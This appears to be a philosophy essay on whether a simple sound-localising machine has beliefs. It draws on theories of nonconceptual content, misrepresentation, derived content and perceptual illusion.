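The machine raises the same difficulty. After a clap on the right, version 2 has a number in its memory. We could express its content as "there is a sound at 30°", "there is prey over there" or "turn this far". If a loudspeaker at 30° plays a recording of a mouse, the first is true, the second is false, and the third is neither because it is an instruction. We have already rejected the instruction reading for version 3. "Prey" seems too specific, because none of the four versions distinguishes prey from other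 sources of sound. But Stich's point applies to "sound" as well. People know that sounds come from events, travel through air and fade with distance. Version 2 represents none of this, and version 4 represents at most a little of it, since it treats a solid wall as a place a sound can't have come from.

Carruthers's reply is less convincing for the machine than for animals. A dog may have inner concepts that nobody has discovered, but we know everything inside the machine. If several descriptions still fit the machine equally well, ignorance isn't the reason.

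A defender can accept this and say that the content is coarse. If contents are sets of possible worlds, the machine's state may separate situations in which the noise comes from the right from those in which it doesn't, without drawing all the distinctions that our words draw. Christopher Peacocke points out that we can see exactly how far away something is without seeing the distance in inches or in centimetres. In the same way, "30°" and "0.52 radians" specify the same direction, and the observer chooses which to use. The machine's memory uses some unit, but this is a fact about the vehicle that carries the content. Premise 3 then survives in a weaker form, since an observer can specify roughly what the state represents, in words that are slightly too specific.

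### Content without concepts

We have been assuming that a state can have content even if its bearer lacks the concepts we use to state it. Philosophers call this nonconceptual content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) credits the philosopher Gareth Evans with introducing the notion in 1982. One of his arguments was that we can see the difference between two very similar shades of red, but most of us have no separate concept for each shade. We judge that both are red, although what we see is more specific.

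John McDowell replied that we do have concepts for such shades, because we can look at a sample and think "that shade". Critics object that somebody who has a concept must be able to use it again later, and we often can't recognise a shade a short time after seeing it, though we saw it in full detail. The same is plausibly true of the direction of a sound. A listener may notice that one clap came from slightly to the left of another, but be unable to recognise either direction later.

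Evans also observed, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), that when we hear a sound as coming from a certain direction, we don't have to work out which way to turn our heads to look for its source. He held that hearing the direction consists at least partly in being disposed to act in suitable ways. We describe the direction with terms like "to the right" or "behind", which get part of their meaning from actions like turning and reaching.

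This comes close to describing our machine, and it supports the idea that an observer can use a spatial term for a state of something that has no spatial vocabulary. But Evans did not say that such a state is a belief. On his account, information from the senses is at first nonconceptual and unconscious, and it becomes conscious only when it serves as input to a system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons. Versions 1 to 3 have no such system, and version 4 has one only if checking a reading against a map counts as reasoning.

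Many of the examples in this debate involve people who have plenty of concepts but lack the particular ones in question, whereas the machine may have none at all. Peacocke at first argued that a creature without any concepts could not have nonconceptual content either. He claimed that to represent places as parts of an objective world, a creature must build up a picture of its surroundings, recognise places again and keep track of its own changing position, and that this takes at least a rudimentary concept of oneself. José Luis Bermúdez answered that a creature could do all this without any such concept, and Peacocke eventually agreed.

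Although Peacocke and Bermúdez disagreed about the concept, they agreed about the abilities, so the outcome is less favourable to the machine than it looks. Version 2 tracks how far it has turned, but it doesn't represent its surroundings and can't recognise a place it has been to before. Only version 4, with its map, has anything like the abilities they describe.

### Must a believer have concepts?

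Even if the machine's state has nonconceptual content, someone can object that beliefs, unlike perceptions, require concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats belief as a paradigm case of a state with conceptual content. It also discusses the conceptual constraint, a widely held principle that we should specify what somebody believes using only concepts the believer has. If you believe your car is in the driveway, a report of your belief in the vocabulary of particle physics would misrepresent how you think of the situation, even if it described exactly the situation that makes your belief true.

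The constraint conflicts directly with premise 3, at least if the state in question is to be a belief. If the constraint holds, we may not say that the machine believes a *sound* comes from *30° to the right* unless it has those concepts, and no other report is obviously better. Nonconceptual content therefore both helps and hurts the action-guidance view. It helps explain how a machine without concepts could represent anything, but philosophers often introduce it by contrasting perception with belief.

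One reply is that perceptions and beliefs may have the same kind of content. Richard Heck pointed out that Evans's kind of argument leaves that possibility open, since it shows only that we can *perceive* something without having certain concepts. If the contents are of the same kind, a critic can still insist that only beliefs require concepts, but then has to explain why. Bermúdez doubts that anybody can do so without appealing to a difference in content. Robert Stalnaker, who takes all contents to be sets of possible worlds, gives up the conceptual constraint altogether, since few believers have any idea what a possible world is.

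Another reply is that belief does require concepts, but concepts are easy to have. In *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, Byrne (2021) proposes that having the concept *dog* is just believing something about dogs as such, for example that Fido is a dog, that dogs bark or that dogs are Martian robots. On this view, anything that has beliefs also has concepts. Byrne also rejects Davidson's claim that belief requires language, and concludes that bees have beliefs and concepts.

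Byrne's definition undermines the objection that the machine can't have beliefs because it has no concepts. To show that it lacks the concept of sound, we would first have to show that it has no beliefs about sounds, which is the question at issue. But the definition doesn't support the view that the machine has beliefs either, because it implies that the machine has the concept if it has the belief, not that it has either.

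The critic therefore needs a more demanding notion of a concept, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes several. On the most minimal view, having a concept of sounds on the right just means being able to tell them from other things, so even version 1 might qualify. On a richer view, it means appreciating what would justify the judgement that a sound is on the right. On the most demanding view, it means being able to give and defend that justification, which many philosophers think requires language. (Evans required that concepts recombine freely.) The most demanding view excludes the machine, but also dogs and young infants. Byrne accepts that a belief without good grounds can be defective, but denies that the believer must be able to offer a justification, or say anything at all. This seems right insofar as we can criticise a belief even if its owner can't defend it. But it doesn't tell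 us whether a state that nobody would think of criticising, like the voltage in version 1, is a belief.

### Why a defence of animal belief may not cover the machine

If these replies succeed, a creature can have beliefs without language, and without concepts in any demanding sense. That would remove some objections to saying that the machine has beliefs. But several of the reasons for attributing beliefs to animals don't apply to the machine.

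Byrne attributes beliefs to bees because they perceive and because it seems natural to say that they know things. They can learn to fly through mazes and can tell two objects from three. He doesn't extend this to every organism that reacts to its surroundings. He sees no need to suppose that single-celled paramecia perceptually represent their environment, because it is enough to say that they register the stimulation reaching them. Version 1 registers the delay between its microphones in much the same way. Versions 2 to 4 do more with the delay, but none of them learns anything the way a bee learns a maze.

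People also argue for animal minds from evolution. If human mental faculties evolved gradually, we should expect to find simpler forms of them in other species. Andrews and Radenovic warn that this hypothesis should be tested, not assumed, because a genetic change could have produced an entirely new mental trait in humans. The argument doesn't support attributing a mind to a machine, which shares no ancestors with us. An animal that behaves as we do may well have inherited a similar mechanism, whereas Webb's robots turned towards songs because engineers had built them to.

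Roskies relies partly on the practical rationality of animals. Their ancestors survived by achieving goals such as finding food, and we can often explain what animals do by assuming that they want something and have a sensible idea of how to get it. Versions 1 and 2 have no goals of their own, so we can't explain their behavior this way. Version 3 has a state that sets its goal, but it is no better off if it reaches the goal than if it misses it.

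Some defences of animal belief undermine the case for the machine. Hutto solves the puzzle about the dog by denying that its belief has any content. The dog is in a state directed at a situation, which is enough for a basic kind of belief, but the state doesn't represent the situation as being one way or another and so can't be true or false. Only beliefs that depend on language have content. Andrews and Radenovic also want to understand animal belief without representation. On either view the dog can still have its belief, but premise 1 no longer supports the argument for the machine, which starts from an inner state that represents something, because animals don't believe things by having such states. A defender who follows Hutto would have to show instead that the machine is directed at the source of the sound as a dog is directed at a cat. Hutto explains the dog's directedness by the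 history of organisms that succeeded by responding to natural signs.

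## What fixes the machine's content, and when it is in error

If premise 1 is true and the number in the machine's memory represents where a sound comes from, the machine must be able to store that number when the sound comes from somewhere else, and the number must then be false. In this respect the number must be like a weather report, which can be false about how much rain has fallen, and unlike the depth of a puddle, which depends on the rainfall but can't be false about it.

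A false number is not the same as an unhelpful one. Suppose somebody claps at 30° to the right of version 2, and the machine turns to face them and drops a wheel off the edge of a step. The number it stored was true, although acting on it did harm. Now suppose an echo makes the machine turn right just before a second person starts clapping there. That turn was useful, but the number seems to have been false when the machine stored it. Philosophers have several accounts of what would make it false, and these accounts mostly agree about echoes but not about a machine with faulty wiring.

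### An echo from a wall

When a person clapped 40° to its left, Version 4 used its map and camera to reject the echo. Version 2 has only microphones, so it stores +30 (positive numbers are for angles to the right), turns towards the wall and stops with the person 70° to its left.

If the number only carries information, it cannot be false. Dretske started from the way one event indicates another, as a doorbell's ring indicates that somebody is pressing the button. If a short circuit makes the bell ring, the ring doesn't indicate this, even if it normally does, so the information is missing rather than false. Similarly, after the echo, +30 still carries information about the delay, but none about where the person is.

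Dretske's fuller theory allows for error by adding functions. A state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and it misrepresents when it fails to perform that function. (*Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (Richardson 1996) discusses this theory in connection with locating sounds.) The number in version 2 has the function of indicating the direction of the source, so it is false after the echo. But it has this function only because the designer gave it one, and Dretske didn't think functions of this kind could explain how a mind represents things. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici 2012) describes a version of Dretske's theory in which states acquire functions through learning. When a state that responds to some feature of the world leads to behaviour that brings a reward, the reward strengthens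 the link between the state and the behaviour. Version 2 doesn't learn, so its number can't acquire a function this way.

Another approach, success semantics, determines the number's content from what the number makes the machine do. J. T. Whyte developed it from Ramsey's remark about the chicken. On this theory, a belief that p is a state that combines with the agent's desires to cause behaviour that would satisfy them if p were true. The number +30 causes a turn of 30° to the right, which leaves the machine facing the source only if the source is 30° to the right. The number's content is therefore that the source is 30° to the right, which is false after the echo.

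However, the theory explains beliefs in terms of desires, so it also has to explain what makes a desire a desire for one thing rather than another. Whyte started with basic desires and proposed, roughly, that each is for whatever ends its influence on behaviour in a way that also reinforces the behaviour that led there. Nothing reinforces version 2's behaviour, so we again have to use the designer's purpose in place of a desire.

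Ruth Millikan, who explains content through biological function, also considers how a representation is used. *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates her analysis with a monkey's call. The calling monkey is the producer of the signal, the responding monkey is the consumer, and the consumer's behaviour determines when the call is true. In our machine, the circuit that measures the delay is the producer and the circuit that drives the wheels is the consumer. The wheel circuit's function is to turn the machine towards the source. When it receives +30, it can do this as the designer intended only if the source is 30° to the right, so the number is false after the echo. No part is broken, but as Millikan notes in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), a producing device sometimes has to work in conditions that are not normal for performing its function.

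Dennett's intentional stance gives the same result. An observer who knows that the machine is meant to face people who clap, and sees it turn to the wall, would naturally say that it took the clap to come from the wall. This description explains the turn and predicts what the machine will do if the person claps again.

### A clap from behind, and the disjunction problem

Version 2 also stores +30 for a clap behind it at 150°, so it ends up facing the wrong way. Claps at 150° cause the machine to store +30 just as reliably as claps at 30° do. If a state represents whatever reliably causes it, +30 means that the source is at 30° *or* at 150°. The stored number is then true, although we would like to call it false.

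Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, since a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it. *Covariance II* explains how it arises for what Fodor called the crude causal theory, which says that a symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it. If a wallaby makes somebody think "kangaroo", a theory like this may imply that they correctly thought "kangaroo or wallaby". We can make any error count as correct by adding another "or". In the machine's case, we could even say that the number represents only the delay, which would make it correct after both the echo and the clap from behind.

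Fodor's solution was that errors in using a symbol depend on its correct uses, but not vice versa. We sometimes mistake a cow for a horse, but only because horses cause us to think "horse". If horses stopped causing that thought, cows would too, but if we learned never to confuse the two, horses would still cause it. This doesn't help with the machine, because claps in front and claps behind both produce +30, and neither link depends on the other. With a foam screen behind the microphones, only claps in front would produce +30, and with one in front, only claps behind would. Both links depend on the sines of 30° and 150° being equal.

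It helps more to consider how the machine uses the number. A turn of 30° to the right succeeds if the source is at 30° and fails if it is at 150°, which is a reason to leave "or at 150°" out of the content. The number varies more reliably with the delay than with the direction of the source, but the turn succeeds because of where the source is. This is a reason not to say that the number represents the delay, a question the earlier discussion of premise 1 left open.

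A different machine could use the same number for something else. Suppose it turned only 10° to the right after the first clap and waited for another. The second reading would be 20° if the source had been at 30°, and 40° if it had been at 150°, so the machine could work out which it was before turning further. It would be reasonable to say that the first +30 in that machine meant "at 30° or at 150°", and a clap from behind would not make it false.

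Success conditions can put too much into the content. If the floor is wet, the wheels may slip so that the machine turns only 20° when it should turn 30°. Strictly speaking, the turn succeeds only if the source is at 30° *and* the wheels don't slip, but it would be strange to say that the number represents the state of the floor. The general objection is that if true beliefs guarantee success, every failure must be due to a false belief. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* argues that Ramsey's idea, properly understood, doesn't overburden belief in this way. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, is not convinced by the revisions other philosophers have made to defend the theory.

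The obvious answer is that the machine's content is whatever makes the turn succeed when everything else works as the designer assumed. But this answer relies on what the machine was for, as Millikan's does.

The design also suggests why the number can represent a source in front even though the microphones can't exclude one behind. The designer presumably expected most people to clap in front of the machine and accepted some mistakes. Dennett discusses a similar case in fish, many of which react quickly to patterns that are symmetrical about a vertical axis. In nature, such a pattern usually means that another animal, possibly a predator, is facing them. If we want to know what the mechanism is for, it makes more sense to say that it detects an animal looking at the fish and sometimes gives false alarms than to say that it detects only symmetry and is never wrong.

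Not everyone thinks such answers solve the disjunction problem. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports a conversation with three philosophers who said it was accepted wisdom at Rutgers University, where Fodor taught, that nobody had solved it. The blogger had thought that Dretske, Millikan and Fodor had made important progress.

### Cables swapped at the factory

Suppose somebody at the factory swapped the connections of the left and right microphones, so the machine has never worked properly. When a person claps at 30° to the right, it stores −30 and turns 30° to the left, so the person is now 60° to its right. After a second clap it turns 60° to the left, and the person is 120° to its right. After a third it turns another 60° and stops with its back to them. The delay is then zero, so further claps have no effect.

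The accounts disagree about whether the number this machine stores is wrong. On the bare information account, nothing is wrong with −30. It reliably goes with sources on the right, so it carries the information that the source is at 30° or 150° to the right. The fault is that the wheels respond by turning left. If we add the function the designer assigned, −30 is supposed to indicate a source on the left, and it is false every time. If the machine could learn, and were rewarded for facing the source, it would come to turn right when it stored −30. On Dretske's learning theory, the number would then acquire the function of indicating a source on the right, and would be true.

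On the success account, −30 is false every time, because it causes a turn to the left, which would succeed only if the source were on the left. The content depends on what would make the turn succeed, so −30 can have this content even though no such turn has ever succeeded. Again, this assumes that the machine's goal is to face sounds. If its goal were to turn away from them, the same turn would succeed when the source is on the right, and −30 would be true.

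On Millikan's account the number is also false, because the machine is a faulty copy of a design in which −30 goes with sources on the left. A part can have a function it has never performed. Very few sperm cells ever fertilise an egg, for example, but that is still their function. On this account the error comes from the wiring between the microphones and the circuit that measures the delay.

An interpreter could explain the machine's behavior in two ways. It may be trying to face the person and always getting the direction wrong, or trying to turn its back on them and getting the direction right. Someone who knew nothing about the factory would probably prefer the second explanation, since it doesn't require the machine to be always wrong.

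Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a rule that supports this choice. To decide whether an animal is trying to get food, we compare its situation with others that are similar, as far as its senses can tell, and in which it really can get food. It must move in a way that would probably succeed in those situations. This allows for occasional errors. If we apply the rule to sounds, a normal version 2 that turns towards an echo passes, because turning that way usually works when the microphones receive such a signal. The miswired machine fails, because turning left nearly always takes it further from facing the source. We therefore have no reason to say that it is trying to face sounds. (By Bennett's standards, version 2 is probably too simple to be trying to do anything.)

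Dennett thinks we also need to know what a thing is for. His example is a vending machine, which Dewhurst also uses in *Rejecting the Received View*. The machine was built to accept American quarters, but it also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas, which are the same size, shape and weight. Both coins put it into the same internal state. In the United States, it makes a mistake when it accepts a quarter-balboa. But if a drinks company in Panama chooses the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, accepting a quarter becomes the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks that if two interpretations are equally well supported, there is no further fact about which one is correct.

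Suppose, similarly, that a sound engineer wants a sound-turning machine that turns away from noise, and the factory builds one with the same parts and wiring as the faulty machine. The two behave in the same way, but on the design account, −30 is always false in the faulty machine and always true in the one built to order. We can't tell which machine has the true number by examining them, even with a complete circuit diagram. Anyone who thinks that what a machine believes depends only on what is inside it must reject this account.

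Now suppose the factory worker also swapped the wires to the two motors, so the mistakes cancel out. After a clap on the right, the machine stores −30, turns right and faces the person. On the success account, −30 now represents a source on the right and is true. If the original design fixes the content, −30 still represents a source on the left, so it is always false even though the machine works perfectly.

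Mendelovici discusses representations like this, which are wrong in the same way all the time. If objects don't have colours, our experiences of colour may be an example. You could still find your red car in a car park, because you would wrongly see it as red every time. She argues that theories such as Dretske's and Millikan's can't easily allow for representations that are always false but otherwise work well, because these theories identify errors by finding something else that has gone wrong. The machine with both mistakes does have something else wrong with it, which is its wiring. But if the factory noticed that the machine worked and used it as the model for new machines, the new ones would have no fault. On Millikan's account, −30 in the new machines would presumably represent a source on the right.

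This result seems reasonable to me for the machine, even if Mendelovici is right about colour. We have some reason to insist that we see the car as *red*, whatever our experience tracks, because it looks red to us. We have no similar reason to insist that −30 means "left" in the new machines. It meant that in the old ones only because of how the designer planned to use it.

### Whose content is it?

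Premise 3 is that an observer can put the machine's content into words. This raises no problem if the content is already there for the observer to describe. But we have repeatedly had to ask what the designer or the owner wanted, which suggests that people may be giving the machine its content.

Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, describes John Searle's argument that a computer could pass for a human in conversation just by running a program, without understanding anything. Searle thinks that human mental states are about things in their own right, because they involve understanding. A computer's states, he thinks, are about things only metaphorically at best, and what they are about derives from the people who use the computer. Philosophers call these two kinds of content original and derived. For example, Sydney's belief that there is beer in the fridge has original content, while the note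 on the fridge door has derived content, because it means something only to people who can read it.

If Searle is right, the number in version 2 is like the note. It guides the wheels, but it represents the direction of the sound only to us. If premise 1 requires the number to represent something for the machine, premise 1 is false. If derived content is enough for premise 1, Searle would reject premise 4, because a state that means something only to us isn't a belief of the machine. Either way, on his view, the machine doesn't believe anything. The weak point in his argument is the idea of understanding, which, as Allen points out, he doesn't make entirely clear.

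Dewhurst gives a further reason to think that content in computers depends on observers. Suppose a component produces five volts when both of its inputs are at five volts, and otherwise produces zero. If five volts stands for "true", the component computes "and". If zero volts stands for "true", it computes "or". Nothing in the component determines which label to use. Version 2, however, has wheels, so it either ends up facing the source or doesn't, whatever we call the stored number. But it has no goal of its own that would make facing the source a success. On the success account, then, content depends less on observers than Dewhurst's example suggests, but it still depends on the machine's designer.

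Dennett accepts that the machine's content is derived but denies that ours is any different. In his thought experiment, you want to hibernate until 2401, so you build a robot to carry your capsule, find energy and avoid danger. You can't instruct it while you are unconscious, so it has to plan, learn from its mistakes and perhaps cooperate with other robots. Anyone who thinks machines have only derived content must say that all of the robot's content comes from your purposes. But according to Richard Dawkins, our bodies are survival machines for our genes. Natural selection shaped us much as you shaped the robot, except that it had no intentions. Dennett concludes that if the robot's content is derived, so is ours.

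Bennett agrees with Dennett that what an animal thinks depends on its relation to its surroundings, not just on the animal itself. He doesn't agree that its thoughts must get their content from something else, such as evolution. People explained one another's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. Bennett thinks the content of an animal's thoughts depends on how it behaves, and would behave, in various environments, not on how it came to be that way. This seems right to me as an account of how we attribute beliefs. Dennett could reply that our reasons for attributing a belief needn't include everything that gives it its content, but he would then need another argument that evolution gives beliefs their content.

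If Dennett is right, we can't refuse to attribute beliefs to version 2 just because its content is derived, but that doesn't show that it has beliefs. He would say that we can describe the machine as believing that the sound comes from the right if this helps us predict what it does, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it *really* believes this.

Dretske's position is between these two. He thought a machine could not have original content when it was first built, but could acquire it by learning. On this view, Version 2 would have no beliefs, but a machine that learned which way to turn might. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end point at which the state's content becomes fixed, so any choice of when mistakes become possible is arbitrary. Dennett added that if learning can give a state content, natural selection should be able to as well. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes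 other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, and this behaviour plainly has a purpose. Dretske accepted that his view left no room for innate beliefs.

Training raises a similar question about artificial neural networks. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes an imaginary network that gives a mortgage applicant a score of 550, and asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The network's programmers trained it on old credit cases, but with other data the same initial program could have assessed people's political views. Here the training seems to matter more than what anyone intended for a particular part of the network, although people still chose the data and decided which outputs counted as good.

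### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, thinks content is something theorists add to their explanations, in humans as well as machines. In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) describes this as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. Egan thinks the inner states are real but denies that they stand in a special relation to what they are about. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she says the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.

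We can explain version 2 in the way Egan recommends. The machine computes a mathematical function from delays to angles, and we can describe the circuits that compute it. We can also describe the machine's normal environment, in which most sounds come from in front and the direct sound usually arrives before any echo. Together these facts explain why the machine usually ends up facing the source, without our having to say that the number *represents* the source's direction. If we do say so, we are adding what she calls a gloss, an informal description that is useful for some purpose, such as dividing the machine's turns into accurate ones and mistakes.

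The choice of gloss depends partly on what we want to explain. Egan's example is a frog that catches flies. We can say that its inner state means "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain how it survives, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works. Similarly, an engineer repairing the miswired machine may say that −30 means "left" and is false. Somebody studying how the microphone signals vary with the source may say that it means "right" and is true. On Egan's view, they don't have to settle which of them is correct.

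If the number has content only relative to a gloss, whether it represents the direction of the sound depends partly on our purposes. This is awkward for the action-guidance view, because Premise 1 was supposed to state a fact about the machine from which we could infer that it had a belief. But Egan says the content of human brain states also depends on a gloss, so her view doesn't show that the machine differs from us.

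It also doesn't prevent us from attributing beliefs to people. In her *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan says that when we attribute beliefs we look for causes of behaviour, but we also judge whether the behaviour is rational and encourage people to meet standards of rationality. She denies that this practice commits us to sentences in the head. We can attribute beliefs to version 2 to predict where it will turn, but there would be no point in telling it that it ought to have considered the echo. That might be a reason to say that the machine doesn't believe anything, but the reason concerns how it responds to criticism, not whether its states have content.

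In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies object that Egan can't separate content from the scientific theory in this way. She is a realist about vehicles, the physical states that carry content, but neuroscientists can't tell just by looking at a brain which of its many signals are vehicles. They choose something the animal may be representing, such as a feature of an image, and look for neural activity that varies with it. As they learn more, they may revise both the content and the vehicle, for example by deciding that a group of cells carries the content rather than a single cell. Mace and Roskies conclude that if the vehicles are part of the theory, so is the content that helps to identify them. They suspect that Egan will have to become a realist about both or a pragmatist about both.

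Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, agrees that researchers need to find out what neural activity varies with and that this relation is part of the theory. But she says the feature it varies with only helps determine the content and isn't the content itself. A researcher may start with the idea that certain cells represent edges and later replace it with a more accurate description. The idea helped the researcher find the vehicle, but it doesn't follow that the vehicle has that content essentially. Egan also points out that we want a theory to apply in environments where the original gloss would make no sense.

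If we had version 2 without its circuit diagram, we could find its memory by clapping in different places and looking for a component whose state varied with our position. We would also find that the memory holds +30 for claps at both 30° and 150°. We could discover this before deciding whether +30 means "at 30°" or "at 30° or at 150°". This supports Egan's distinction between what a state varies with and what it represents. But it doesn't show that the choice between the two contents is only a matter of our purposes, since the machine's turn works for one clap and fails for the other. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that in some areas of cognitive science content is part of the theory and not just a gloss. To show that the same is true of version 2, a defender of premise 1 would need to find something that the number's content explains but the circuits and the machine's surroundings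 don't.

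## Illusions and the difference between perceiving and believing

The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two horizontal lines of the same length. One has short strokes at its ends that fold back over the line like arrowheads, and the other has strokes that spread outwards. The line with the spreading strokes looks longer. Howe and Purves (2005), in *The Müller-Lyer illusion explained by the statistics of image–source relationships*, call this the best known and most controversial of the classical geometrical illusions. If Sydney measures the lines and finds that both are 10 cm long, Sydney knows that they are equal, but they still look unequal. Even people who study perception for a living, and have seen the figure countless times, still see one line as longer, as Helton (2015) points out in *Two Worlds, One Mind*.

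Sydney now has a visual state that represents the lines as unequal and a state, produced by measuring, that represents them as equal. The visual state can guide action. If asked for the longer line before measuring, Sydney would have pointed to the one with the spreading strokes, and would do so again after forgetting the measurement. If every state that has content and can guide action is a belief, Sydney believes both that the lines are equal and that they are not. That seems a strange thing to say about someone who has just measured them. But if the visual state isn't a belief, having content and being able to guide action is not enough for belief, and premise 4 is false.

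Version 4 of the machine raised a similar problem, because it overruled a microphone reading that it would have followed if the camera had been off. Few people have firm opinions about what such a machine believes, but most of us have an opinion about Sydney.

We could avoid the problem by denying that the visual state has any content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* describes several such views, including Charles Travis's. He holds that seeing only presents us with things, and that truth and falsity arise when we take those things to be a certain way. If you see Sid and Pia touch hands at dinner, you may wrongly take them to be having an affair, but nothing you saw was false. Similarly, Travis could say that Sydney sees two lines and, because of the ruler, takes them to be equal. A defender of the machine can hardly use this answer, though. If human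 eyes represent nothing until somebody makes a judgement, it is hard to see why a reading from two microphones should represent where a sound comes from. The answer would save premise 4 by giving up premise 1.

### Two beliefs at once

A bolder answer is that Sydney really has both beliefs. Evans thought the illusion showed that perceiving is different from believing, because the lines still look unequal to people who are sure they are equal. Byrne replies that this follows only if nobody believes both that the lines are equal and that they are unequal, and people do sometimes have contradictory beliefs.

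Byrne's positive argument starts from simpler animals. He thinks they never reject what they perceive, so there was no evolutionary pressure to separate perceiving something from accepting it. We probably inherited this arrangement and later developed an ability to inhibit the beliefs that come with perception. Sydney's visual belief would then be rather like a delusion, in that it persists despite the evidence and has little effect on Sydney's other beliefs.

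At least one animal seems to see the illusion much as we do. *Processing of the Müller-Lyer illusion by a Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)* (Pepperberg, Vicinay and Cavanagh, 2008) describes tests of Alex, a parrot who could name in English the colour of the bigger or smaller of two objects, or say "none" if they were the same size. The researchers showed him Müller-Lyer figures with lines of different colours and asked which colour was bigger or smaller. His answers fitted the illusion in 32 of 50 tests in which people would see it. If Alex had beliefs at all, it is natural to say that in those 32 tests he believed one line was longer. On Byrne's view, Sydney has the same belief and a second one that limits its effects.

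Quilty-Dunn argues in *Believing in Perceiving* that the visual belief would survive the measurement because perceptual beliefs form automatically. An animal that sees a tiger had better believe at once that there is a tiger, without first checking whether this fits its other beliefs. A full check would be slow, and it is unclear how a mind could pick out the relevant beliefs from so many. If the process that forms perceptual beliefs ignores background beliefs, it will also ignore the belief that came from the ruler, so the false belief will last as long as Sydney keeps looking at the lines.

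Sydney will deny believing that the lines are unequal. Quilty-Dunn answers that we don't endorse all our beliefs. To endorse a belief, in his sense, is to attribute it to oneself and be willing to assert and defend it. He imagines somebody who edges away from a person of another race on the subway, briefly notices the racist belief behind the movement, and rejects it without getting rid of it.

One might object that a state with so little effect on what Sydney says and does can't be a belief. Quilty-Dunn replies that the usual effects of any belief can be blocked, and that some of them may remain in illusions. For example, a tiger in realistic virtual reality may frighten someone who knows it isn't there. He also cites a 1993 experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, in which partly distracted people drew inferences from statements they had been told were false. Apparently nobody had done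 a similar experiment on perception. He proposes testing whether people are slower to reject a false statement about a figure when they can see the illusion, though he had not yet run this test. He thinks a delay would suggest that they had to overcome a false belief. But overcoming a misleading appearance that was not a belief might cause the same delay, so the test may not distinguish the two views.

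Helton's objection to these supposed beliefs is that they can't respond to evidence. She argues that any belief ought to be revised when sufficiently strong evidence against it is available, and that if a state ought to be revised, it must be possible to revise it. All beliefs can therefore be revised in the light of evidence. This still allows for many irrational beliefs, including those that survive because people look only for evidence in their favour, since such people *could* change their minds. Sydney can't make the lines look equal by thinking about the ruler, so how they look is not a belief. (Helton notes that people who grew up among buildings with fewer sharp corners may not see the illusion. But this concerns how their visual system developed, not whether adults can correct it by reasoning.)

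Byrne thinks beliefs can be more stubborn than this. He discusses a man who trembles in a cage hung high above the ground, despite convincing evidence that he is safe. According to the philosopher Tamar Gendler, the trembling doesn't come from a belief that he is in danger, because beliefs change when the evidence does. Byrne objects that although beliefs *should* change with the evidence, it doesn't follow that they do. Helton argues that they must at least be able to change, because "ought" implies "can". That principle is open to doubt, since somebody who has gambled away the rent still ought to pay it. But it is more plausible in Sydney's case. Byrne says that people may deserve blame if they persist in a belief despite compelling evidence, and nobody would blame Sydney for how the lines look. Byrne could reply that Sydney has an excuse, but it would be simpler to say that Sydney doesn't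 believe the lines are unequal.

Even if Byrne and Quilty-Dunn are right about Sydney, that gives only limited support to the idea that the machine has beliefs. Quilty-Dunn calls the visual state a belief because he thinks it can serve as a premise in inferences and combine directly with desires, not merely because it represents something and can steer behaviour. If Sydney sees an apple and wants one, for instance, the perceptual belief and the desire together dispose Sydney to reach for it. Version 2 has no separate desire for its number to combine with, and it draws no inferences.

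### Overruled states and inclinations to believe

A defender who doesn't want to attribute contradictory beliefs to Sydney could say that the visual state stops guiding action, and so stops being a belief, once a ruler measurement contradicts it, even though the lines look the same as before. This isn't absurd, because on Fodor's account, too, whether an inner item is a belief depends on how the organism uses it, and that use can change while the item stays the same.

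But an overruled state probably still guides some behavior. The virtual tiger may make people step back as well as frighten them. If we ask Sydney to draw the lines as they look, the visual state will guide the pencil. The defender could say that Sydney draws from a belief about how the lines look, but this already requires distinguishing that belief from the visual state.

Accepting the proposal also requires a stricter condition for belief than the one in premise 4. The visual state can still guide action, and would do so if Sydney forgot the ruler. To exclude it, as with the overruled reading in version 4, the defender has to say that a belief is a state that guides action *unless the agent's other information overrules it*.

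David Armstrong and George Pitcher proposed a closer link between perception and belief. The simplest such theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that to have a perceptual experience is to acquire a belief by using one's senses. Known illusions are the standard objection, since Sydney doesn't come to believe that the lines are unequal. Armstrong and Pitcher therefore held that an experience is a *disposition* to form a belief. Sydney is disposed to believe that the lines are unequal and would believe this if it weren't for the ruler. This removes the contradiction, because we can be inclined to believe something without believing it.

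However, people can have such a disposition without the experience. A totally deaf person may be disposed to believe that there is music next door because a friend said so, but they don't hear any music. We could say instead that the experience is whatever state of the senses produces the disposition. This seems right, but it leaves open what sort of state that is.

Tim Crane uses another illusion to raise a different problem. If you watch a waterfall for a while and then look at a rock beside it, the rock seems to move and yet to stay where it is. Crane took this to be a single experience with contradictory content, and concluded that its content isn't made up of concepts. D. H. Mellor replied that there are two mechanisms, one for seeing that something is moving and one for seeing that it has moved. Each inclines us to believe something, and the inclinations conflict until one overrides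 the other.

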